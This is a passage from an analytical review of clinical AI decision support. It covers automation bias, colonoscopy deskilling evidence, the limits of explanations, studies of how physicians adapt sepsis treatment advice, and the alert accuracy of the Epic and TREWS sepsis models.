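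Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors planted in half the cases scored 73.3%. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. If the second group did as well as the first on the cases without errors, they were right on about 62% of the cases with errors. Many of them evidently noticed that something was wrong or never consulted the advice.

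Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias, but part of it may come from the absence of good advice. Doctors in the comparison group had good advice on all six cases, while the other doctors had it on only three and saw planted errors on the rest. A doctor who ignored a planted error and diagnosed the patient unaided could still score lower than a colleague who had a correct answer to consult. Without a third group working alone, the trial can't separate this effect from the harm done by bad advice.

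People don't necessarily follow wrong advice because it comes from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cites an experiment that attributed the same incorrect advice to either an AI or a human expert, and doctors' accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) still overrode about 40% of the wrong advice they received, and the Allegheny call screeners made up for many of the faulty scores. But the screeners had other information about the family. Someone who has only the image or text that the model has already interpreted is in a weaker position to catch its errors.

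### Why checking fails

Even careful professionals can miss errors in a model's output because of when they receive it, how rarely it is wrong and how much work it takes to check. The results of these experiments therefore don't show that the radiologists and doctors were careless.

If the doctor called to the 71-year-old woman on the surgical ward has seen no alert, she may ask early on for a haemoglobin result to look for bleeding. If she has already seen a "probable sepsis" alert, she is likely to start by looking for an infection. She will find a mild fever and a raised heart rate, which fit sepsis but also other explanations. She will then have found support for the alert without doing the haemoglobin test that could have shown it to be wrong.

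A good model also makes few errors, so finding them takes a lot of time. Suppose a model is wrong in 2 cases out of 100 and a doctor needs five minutes to check each case properly. She will spend more than eight hours checking all 100 and find at most two errors. She will also have learned from the other 98 cases that checking made no difference. If the developers halve the error rate, she will find at most one error in the same time. On a busy shift, it is reasonable for her to spend that time on something else unless the errors are likely to be serious.

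How rare a finding is affects what people notice as well as how hard they look. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that sorting mammograms by predicted risk may cause radiologists to unknowingly change their threshold for calling something abnormal, because cancers are more common in the high-risk list than in ordinary screening. A list labelled low-risk might have the opposite effect. Hospitals that divide the work this way, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did, may therefore change how radiologists judge mammograms as well as how much reading they do.

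Some kinds of model output take more work to check than others. If software draws a box around part of an image, a radiologist can quickly look inside it. If a chatbot proposes a diagnosis, the doctor has to weigh the history, examination and test results herself, which is most of the work of making the diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that this may explain why AI has helped clinicians more in detection than in open-ended diagnosis. The explanation is plausible but untested, and a box only makes it quicker to check the area it marks. To check for anything the software missed, the radiologist still has to read the whole scan.

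The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a further difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave an operator to watch for failures. The operator has to take over in the situations the machine can't handle, after months with little practice at the job.

### Colonoscopy with the software off

Colonoscopy is unusually well suited to studying such a loss of skill, because doctors' performance is easy to measure. During the procedure, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are better protected against bowel cancer.

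Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021. The software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software.

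Before the AI software was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI.

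For advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, the number found per colonoscopy hardly changed. This is mildly reassuring for the patients, but these adenomas are too rare for a study of this size to rule out a modest drop in detection.

The main objection to blaming the software is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, argues that the heavier workload alone could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience would lose a skill in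 three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits.

The patients may have changed too. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. Their other figures also leave some doubt about whether loss of skill caused the drop. With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had it, though that difference could be due to chance. Loss of skill should matter less when the software is helping, whereas a rushed schedule or lower-risk patients would reduce detection whether it was on or off.

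Budzyń and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same figures. They suggest that trials comparing colonoscopies with and without polyp-detecting software would exaggerate its benefit if the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it. That is possible, but it assumes that the Polish drop was a loss of skill.

The drop was also uneven. Among the five female endoscopists, detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the 14 men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. It fell most at the centres with the highest initial rates, but a centre that has had an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three whether or not it introduces AI.

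van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, object less to its numbers than to the word "deskilling". They separate automation bias, a failure of judgement about one patient, from *skill reallocation*, in which doctors practise a task less because a tool does it reliably and turn their attention to something else. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the folds of the bowel where polyps hide. They think this is harmless unless institutions fail to keep up the skills that doctors need when the tool is off or wrong. In a reply, Budzyń and two co-authors call their own study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is genuine.

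Two other studies found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not these were adenomas.

| Share of colonoscopies with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
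|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors did better with the software. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was detectably better or worse afterwards than at the start. But three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. That phase also came well over a year after the first, by which time they would normally have improved, so extra practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

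Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be temporary. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' work without the software, the doctors were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. The other study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) by Okumura and colleagues, gives some reason to doubt this explanation. One centre put the software in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. Detection in the rooms without it did not decline, even though the software remained in use in the other rooms. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but points out that the research team included developers of the system. The editorial also wrongly says the Polish drop was largest among less experienced doctors,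 when that study included only experienced ones.

The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is therefore weak, but the studies against it are not strong enough to rule it out. Such a loss is also easiest to detect in colonoscopy. A child-protection agency would struggle to run the same check on its screeners because it cannot quickly count the children they should have noticed.

### Deciding first, pausing and training

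If seeing the output first directs the search, one remedy is to have professionals record their own view before they see it. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether its advice was right or wrong. They would probably keep more of their right answers when the advice was wrong, but also correct fewer of their own mistakes. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording an answer first did not make the task take longer.

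That last result may not apply where the software is meant to save time. A radiologist who already reads every image in full loses little time by noting her answer before she looks at the AI's. But if the Swedish screening programme required two radiologists to read every mammogram independently before seeing the software's score, it would lose the time savings that made the software attractive.

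The Colorado child-protection teams used a simpler version of this arrangement. They heard the whole report before they saw a score, but they didn't have to commit to a decision first. The trial didn't vary the order, so it can't show how much hearing the report first contributed to their success.

Forced pauses have similar drawbacks. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to make online decisions about the nutritional content of meals. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to click to request it. People in these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion with an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced this over-reliance, which is a problem in any hospital where staff can bypass them. At a hotline with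 80 decisions a day, a 30-second wait before each score would also use 40 minutes of staff time a day, mostly on cases where the score was not misleading.

Training takes more time and has less evidence behind it. All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically, yet the planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse, but it does show that a hospital shouldn't count on such a course to solve the problem.

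*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, then tested a combination of two reminders at the moment of decision. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, which planned for 50 participants using ChatGPT-5.1, doctors see a figure for the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. These should take seconds to read. The colour can direct a doctor's attention to doubtful cases, but only if it shows lower confidence when the model is wrong. A reassuring colour might make a mistaken diagnosis harder to question than if there were no colour.

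To preserve skills, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off, and separate checks on how well doctors perform with and without it. Practice on simulated cases takes staff time. Practice on real patients also means withholding the software from them, and in colonoscopy, how much they lose depends on the doctor's experience. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so their patients would lose little. Inexperienced doctors have the most to gain from practising unaided, but they found polyps in about eight more patients in every hundred when the software was on.

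## Explanations and the questioning of an output

Developers also try to reduce reliance on wrong outputs by attaching an explanation to each one. They hope that a doctor who can see why a model recommends a drug will notice when the reason is a bad one. Whether she does depends partly on what the explanation explains, because people use the word for three different things:

- An *account of the computation* describes how the model got from its inputs to its output, such as which blood results counted most.
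- A *justification for the case* gives grounds for thinking that the output is right for this person.
- *Reasons for the people affected* are grounds that a patient, a family or a court can understand and dispute, and professionals sometimes have a legal duty to give them.

### A low urea level

Sepsis can make a patient's blood pressure fall dangerously. Doctors can raise it with intravenous fluid or with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Guidelines leave doctors considerable discretion in balancing the two. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) showed 24 intensive-care clinicians a model that recommends doses of both. The researchers built it by recreating the AI Clinician, a well-known research model from 2018, using the records of 18,143 patients.

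The model assigns the patient to one of 750 groups according to measurements such as vital signs and blood results. For each group, it has estimated from earlier patients' outcomes how good each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses is for survival. It recommends the combination with the highest estimate.

In some cases the clinicians also saw a chart of the five measurements that contributed most to placing the patient in her group. One clinician noticed a low level of blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove. A high level can be a sign of dehydration, so a low one is an odd reason to give fluid. The clinician could not see why it "would lead to starting fluids and not vasopressors", and went against the recommendation.

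The chart covered only the grouping, but the preference for fluid came from the survival estimates. Even a chart of both steps would not have justified giving fluid, because the clinician needed to know whether this patient had lost fluid and whether her heart could cope with more.

Suppose the patient's daughter then asks why her mother is getting fluid when she is already short of breath. Citing the urea level wouldn't answer her question. The doctor might say that her mother's blood pressure is too low to supply her kidneys, that fluid should raise it, and that he will stop if her breathing gets worse. The daughter can argue with that, for instance by telling him that fluid put her mother on a ventilator last year.

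Explaining how a model computes its output is still useful for checking the model before anyone relies on it. People could spot the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma because its rules were readable, and auditors found several faults in the Danish child-protection model by reading its formula. But they had time to study the models and no patient waiting. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that practising clinicians should also be able to see how a model arrives at its recommendations, so that they can question a recommendation, decide whether to keep or change their own view, and get better at their work. The argument is attractive, but it assumes that clinicians can use what they see.

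### Heat maps for a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. The participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. In most cases they also saw a model's estimates, and about half of the participants saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced those estimates.

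The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One, for example, gave every patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The heat map should have exposed the bias, because it highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis.

Without a model, participants were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The heat maps reduced that loss by about 2 points, which could easily be chance, though the results are also compatible with a benefit of up to about 7 points. The biases were cruder than those a hospital would be likely to encounter, so they should have been easier to notice.

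To catch the bias, a participant had to see that the highlighted area was irrelevant, infer that the model was responding to something other than the lungs, and discount its estimate. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that AI models could be systematically biased, so few were looking for it. A heat map also marks only a location, so if it highlights the lungs, a doctor still can't tell whether the model has responded to fluid, a scar or a fault in the image. In several earlier experiments cited by Sivaraman and colleagues, explanations raised people's trust in the model even when that trust was unwarranted, which would make automation bias worse.

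Other kinds of explanation may do better, but the evidence is inconsistent. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) compare two experiments with opposite results. In one, on general-knowledge tasks, similar past examples helped people more than a display of important features. In the other, on chest X-rays, the feature display helped more. They point out that the examples in the first experiment also showed whether the AI had been right about each one, and that the feature display in the second directed people to one region of the X-ray. People may have benefited from knowing the AI's track record or where to look, rather than from the type of explanation.

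### Three radiology departments

Professionals can sometimes question an output that comes with no explanation. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports on a ten-month observational study of 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital, which recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments used AI tools, all of which were based on neural networks and had good published results. The radiologists made their own judgement before looking at the tool's output. In most of the cases the researchers observed, the output differed from the radiologist's judgement and came with no explanation, which left the radiologists less certain.

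In the chest department, the tool circled possible lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer, on CT scans. When it circled something a radiologist had not marked, she went back to the scan, zoomed in, changed the contrast and compared older scans. She also scrolled through the neighbouring slices, because a blood vessel continues from one slice to the next while a nodule stops. One radiologist who had missed three of the circled spots rejected one and added the other two to his report. Another recognised that two circled spots were bits of bone. Lebovitz and colleagues call this work *AI interrogation practices*. The radiologists could hardly spare the time it took, but they valued the tool highly. When it failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist messaged and then phoned the technician before reluctantly finishing without it.

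The breast radiologists mostly dismissed their tool. Each saw over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on a case. The tool marked suspicious areas on the mammogram, including many harmless calcium deposits, and the radiologists glanced at the marks and moved on. They found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant than to find it, and the marks gave them no new information for that decision. A missing mark would not lead them to cancel a biopsy of a worrying area. They may sometimes have been wrong to ignore the tool. In one case, a radiologist recalled a patient because of an area the tool hadn't marked, and a colleague who saw further images a week later judged it benign.

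In the children's department, radiologists estimate a child's *bone age* by comparing a hand X-ray with standard images in a textbook, to see whether growth is delayed. They were enthusiastic about their AI tool at first, because the task looked like simple pattern recognition. The tool's estimate roughly matched theirs in about a third of cases. When it didn't, they could not tell which bones had influenced the estimate, and some began to doubt their own reading. According to Lebovitz and colleagues, radiologists in the breast and children's departments either ignored the output or accepted it without much reflection.

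The radiologists in all three departments judged the case before they saw the output, so deciding first was not enough to make them engage with it. The chest radiologists could examine a definite spot across hundreds of image slices, whereas the children's radiologists had one number and one X-ray. The chest radiologists never found out how the tool had chosen its spots, but they could build a justification for the case themselves or find that there was none.

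Other differences might also explain the pattern. The breast radiologists were under extreme time pressure, and their tool may have been less useful to them. The researchers had no long-term patient outcomes. The chest radiologists felt surer of their final diagnoses, but nobody checked whether those diagnoses were more accurate.

### What the labels leave out

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), an earlier study by the same three researchers, looked at how managers at a major American hospital choose such tools. The managers tried out five AI tools that had all scored highly on standard measures of accuracy, but none met their expectations in practice.

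The developers had measured accuracy against "ground truth" labels, which were qualified experts' conclusions, or what the paper calls *know-what*. The labels leave out *know-how*, which is what experts do to reach a conclusion when they are unsure, such as looking up old scans or asking the treating doctor what prompted the request. Where experts might reasonably disagree, a label also turns one uncertain opinion into the correct answer. A tool can therefore match the labels almost perfectly without doing the work that makes an expert's answer trustworthy.

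A child's hand X-ray might carry the label "seven years", for instance, with no record that the radiologist trusted the fingertips over the wrist. A model trained on thousands of such labels may reach the same number by a different method, but a faithful account of its computation can't include reasons that nobody recorded. Developers can use later outcomes as labels instead of experts' opinions, as the makers of the lung and breast tools did. Outcomes are a better target for the model, but they still don't show how a radiologist would check a doubtful spot.

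### Taking part of a recommendation

A treatment recommendation is harder to check than a circled nodule, because nobody can look at a patient and see which dose would have been best. The 24 clinicians in the 2023 sepsis study each made decisions about four past patients. They had no advice for the first, a one-sentence recommendation for the second, a recommendation and the chart of measurements for the third, and a recommendation with a ranking of five alternative treatments for the fourth. The researchers chose moments when the model disagreed with what doctors had most often done.

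Clinicians rated the advice 0.8 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the chart than as text alone. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so growing familiarity may account for part of the difference. Clinicians chose the same treatment as the model about 42% of the time whichever version they saw, compared with 33% without its advice.

The clinicians thought aloud as they worked, and Sivaraman and colleagues sorted them by how they used the advice:

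| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own assessment throughout |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took up some parts of a recommendation and changed, delayed or rejected others |
| Consider | 3 | Followed a recommendation completely when unsure, and otherwise overrode it |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

One negotiator agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to give fluid first, and add the drug within a couple of hours if her blood pressure didn't respond. Another already thought fluid was needed and was glad to let the model suggest how much. Even the negotiators made half their decisions without influence from the model.

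Clinicians had some good reasons for rejecting the model's advice. The third of its five fluid levels was 75 millilitres over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". The figure was low because the developers had sorted past doses into bins that each held roughly the same number of doses, and patients get little fluid in most four-hour periods. This explains the figure but doesn't give a doctor a reason to order that dose. Eleven clinicians also wanted to collect information the model lacked, for example by raising the patient's legs to see how she responded or doing a bedside ultrasound.

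Negotiating looks sensible, but the study couldn't show whether it led to better treatment, since there was no agreed right answer. Negotiating can also produce a plan that nobody has evaluated. The model estimates the value of a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose given together, so the estimate doesn't apply if a doctor adopts only one of them.

### Pieces of information instead of verdicts

For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman and colleagues divided AI displays into small pieces of information to see how each affected doctors' thinking. The pieces included a risk score, an unusual feature of the case, what other doctors had done for similar patients, and a recommended plan. The researchers followed six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds, then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud through four difficult sepsis cases, three of them with an AI display. They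 identified eleven ways the pieces influenced the doctors' reasoning, one of which was plain acceptance.

Sometimes mentioning an option was enough to make doctors consider it. One patient was a man in his seventies with failing lungs who had received a lot of fluid. Every AI display for his case mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those chose them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them.

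Other pieces of information led doctors to re-examine the case. A display for another patient flagged a history of heart-valve disease, although her latest heart scan had shown none. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked for more evidence and concluded, contrary to the model's suggestion, that she could safely have more fluid. None of the six doctors working without AI gave her more than a litre. In a third case, a doctor disagreed with advice to give neither fluid nor vasopressors and, while working out why, identified a possible diagnosis of kidney failure caused by liver disease.

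The closest thing to a conventional explanation was a list of features the patient shared with similar patients. The researchers saw no sign that it influenced anyone.

Only five or six doctors saw each display for each case. The study also did not measure the quality of their decisions, so it does not show whether doctors who gave the woman more fluid helped or harmed her.

### A recommendation that doctors improved on

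The team's next study, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), did measure quality. It started with a model that finds the 100 past patients most similar to the current one, compares their death rates under each of 12 treatment plans, and recommends the plan with the lowest rate. On the records of 6,928 patients that the model had not trained on, its recommendations looked better overall than the doctors' decisions. That advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as those of patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, where doctors say they most want help.

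The experiment tested whether imperfect advice could still be useful there. In late 2025, 228 American critical-care physicians chose treatments for four to six complex written cases based on real patients. Each case offered 14 to 16 treatments, and five experienced specialists had rated every one without seeing the model's output. A treatment counted as optimal if it had the panel's highest rating for that case. Each physician decided one randomly chosen case unaided. For the others, the researchers randomly assigned physicians to see one recommended treatment, two or three to consider, or one to three to avoid.

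| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did 24.5 points better than the model that produced it. Unaided physicians were already 15.3 points better than the model, so seeing the recommendation may have added the other 9.2 points, but that gain is not statistically significant (p = 0.077). If the gain is real, it is an unusual case of complementarity, in which doctors benefit from a model that is worse than they are.

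*Advice adaptation* may explain how. This means changing a recommendation into a related decision instead of accepting or rejecting it. To measure it, the researchers placed the plans on a grid, with fluid along one side and vasopressors along the other. A plan was *adjacent* to the recommendation if it matched on one treatment and was one step away on the other. For example, if the model recommended a small amount of fluid and no vasopressor, an adjacent plan would be the same amount of fluid with one vasopressor.

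When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose plans adjacent to it 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for unaided physicians on the same cases. When it was good, they chose adjacent plans less often than unaided physicians did (21.3% compared with 48.7%). In the cases with poor recommendations, adjacent plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away. For a woman with a kidney infection and very low blood pressure, the share of physicians choosing to give fluid and add a vasopressor only if the fluid failed rose by 24 percentage points. The model could not have recommended that plan because none of its 12 plans was conditional.

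Sivaraman and colleagues think that disagreeing with a recommendation made the physicians reconsider the patient. Physicians who saw a single recommendation were the most likely to report second-guessing their plan, and one wrote that it felt as if someone were "watching over me". But a habit of moving halfway towards any suggestion could also explain the result. Doing so would often bring physicians close to the recommendation, which in these cases was often close to the best plan. Where the two are far apart, the same habit would lead physicians away from the best plan. The six cases are too few to show how often that would happen, and the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data.

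Adaptation didn't fully protect physicians either. Those shown a recommendation chose exactly that plan 26.8% of the time, while unaided physicians chose it 8.0% of the time. The increase was not clearly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

The measure of quality is also limited because the panel's ratings are expert opinion, and the specialists had to discuss 28 of the 88 plans because their individual ratings were far apart. No patient received any of the treatments. The participants were mostly academic lung specialists who had agreed to take part in a study about AI. They typically spent under two minutes on a case and had no patient to examine.

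The experiment also shows again that explaining how an output was computed can leave important questions unanswered. The recommendation came with a note that it was based on the outcomes of 100 similar patients, which was true and easy to understand. Even so, a causal explanation was among the most common requests in the physicians' comments. This was a reasonable request, because if similar patients rarely died after their doctors stopped fluids and vasopressors, stopping may have been safe, or the doctors may have stopped because those patients were already recovering.

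### Does less prescriptive advice protect judgement?

Many designers would have expected the opposite ranking. If people follow bad recommendations too readily, giving them several options or only a warning seems safer, because they then have to think for themselves. The experiments that made people answer before seeing a suggestion supported this idea, as did some of the team's own interviews.

In this experiment, the less prescriptive displays still influenced physicians' choices. Physicians who saw a list of options to consider chose one of the listed plans 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for unaided physicians, and the increase was similar for good and poor lists. When a list of options to avoid wrongly included a good plan, the share of physicians choosing a plan on that list fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Some physicians found the lists hard to use, and one complained that it was "frustrating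 to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Physicians can more easily compare a single plan with their own and challenge it.

Physicians given one recommendation clearly outperformed those given options to avoid (p = 0.002), but their lead over those given options to consider could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Designers can't assume that a less direct display leaves the doctor's judgement unaffected, though this doesn't mean that advice should always be as direct as possible.

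The result may also not apply to other decisions. These physicians could choose any plan on the grid, including a compromise, without asking anyone. A child-protection screener has to choose between investigating and dismissing, so she has little room to adapt a recommendation to investigate. At the Pittsburgh hotline, she may also need a supervisor to override the default. For sepsis, Sivaraman and colleagues suggest a design, not yet tested, that shows one recommendation first, lets the doctor open further options, and marks the complex cases in which the model is less reliable.

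## Timing, alerts and the rest of the work

The physicians in the sepsis-treatment experiments had the whole case and the advice in front of them at once. On a ward, one nurse records the falling blood pressure at midnight and another notices the confusion at two. A doctor covering several wards orders blood tests by phone, the laboratory runs them, and a pharmacist may have to release the antibiotic. Treating the 71-year-old woman for sepsis takes all of these people and several hours, and the model's output arrives at one point in that process. The output can be correct and still come too late, reach someone who isn't looking after the patient, or recommend a scan that the hospital can't do at night.

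### How much an alert tells anyone

Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis model on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 (5%) have sepsis. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the model raises an alert for 40 of those 50 patients and for 95 of the other 950. Suppose also that staff had begun treating 30 of the 40 before the alert appeared.

| Alerts about | Number |
|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis whom staff are already treating | 30 |
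| Patients with sepsis whom nobody is treating yet | 10 |
| Patients without sepsis | 95 |
| All | 135 |

By the usual measure, 40 of the 135 alerts are right, or 30%. But only 10, or 7%, are for patients with sepsis whom staff weren't already treating for it. If each alert takes five minutes to deal with, staff spend more than eleven hours finding those ten patients. That may be worth it, since sepsis can be fatal, but the time has to come from other patients' care.

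If the same alerts had appeared earlier, when staff were treating only 10 of the 40, 30 of them would have identified patients who weren't yet being treated. The number of useful alerts would have tripled with no change in sensitivity or specificity, so a hospital can't tell how much an alert will help from those two figures. An alert about a patient who is already on antibiotics can still be of some use if it reminds staff of a later step, such as repeating a blood test.

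*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after seeing many that were false or repeated what staff already knew. It is understandable when only ten out of 135 alerts are useful, but those ten look the same as the rest. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that users of most such systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts, unless the hospital assigns dedicated staff. Before Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built its own sepsis system, it had tried alerts for deteriorating patients, which caused considerable fatigue and did not improve outcomes, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020).

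### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which makes health-record software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it about every 15 minutes. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the original version on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

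At the threshold the researchers used, the model flagged 6,971 of the stays. The patient had sepsis in 843 of these (about 12%), and the model missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis. Of the 843 it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly, so an alert might have sped up treatment in about one flagged stay in 38. That is worse than the one in 13 or 14 in the invented example.

Epic and the researchers disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The hospital had switched on alerts in only two units, so the study projected the risk of alert fatigue from the scores rather than observing doctors ignoring thousands of alerts.

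Much of the model's apparent accuracy may have depended on doctors already suspecting sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47, no better than guessing, when they counted only scores from before staff first appeared to suspect sepsis. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because her doctor had already started treating her.

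The AUC of 0.47 may slightly understate the model's performance. Kamran and colleagues counted a lactate test as a sign that staff suspected sepsis, but a doctor can order one while she is still unsure, and an alert an hour later might help her decide. Counting only orders for antibiotics or fluids as recognition raises the AUC to 0.55, which is still poor.

These findings are now partly out of date, because Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 visits and stays at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the original at every site.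 Its correct warnings also came before staff suspected sepsis, by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours depending on the site. The revision therefore seems to have fixed the first version's worst fault.

False alerts remain common. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. These figures count each patient once, but half of the patients at Michigan had at least 93 scores, each of which could cross the threshold. A doctor looking at one high score wants to know whether the patient will develop sepsis soon. Counted that way, staff would have to deal with or silence 21 to 35 high scores for every one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The June 2026 preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a similar gap, with an AUC of 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction. Hospitals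 can silence repeat alerts for a few hours, but this doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

The new version also seems to do better with patients who arrive with sepsis than with those who develop it in hospital, as the woman on the surgical ward may have done. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. The model can't give a reliable score at that point.

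The study also has a selective-labels problem. It counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff took cultures and gave antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do both. Recorded sepsis did not become more common after the sites switched versions, which is somewhat reassuring. The study was not designed to show whether patients did better.

### TREWS and the three-hour window

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), another sepsis model. It replaced a rule-based alert at the community hospital where Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 TREWS users. One physician called the old alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for lactate tests even after a doctor had recorded that the patient didn't have sepsis.

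Staff used TREWS far more than is normal for such systems. Over two years at five hospitals, it raised 31,591 alerts, and clinicians evaluated 89% of them, 73% within three hours. By contrast, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) cites a health system whose staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's model in 2023. Clinicians didn't always agree with the TREWS alerts they evaluated, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of them.

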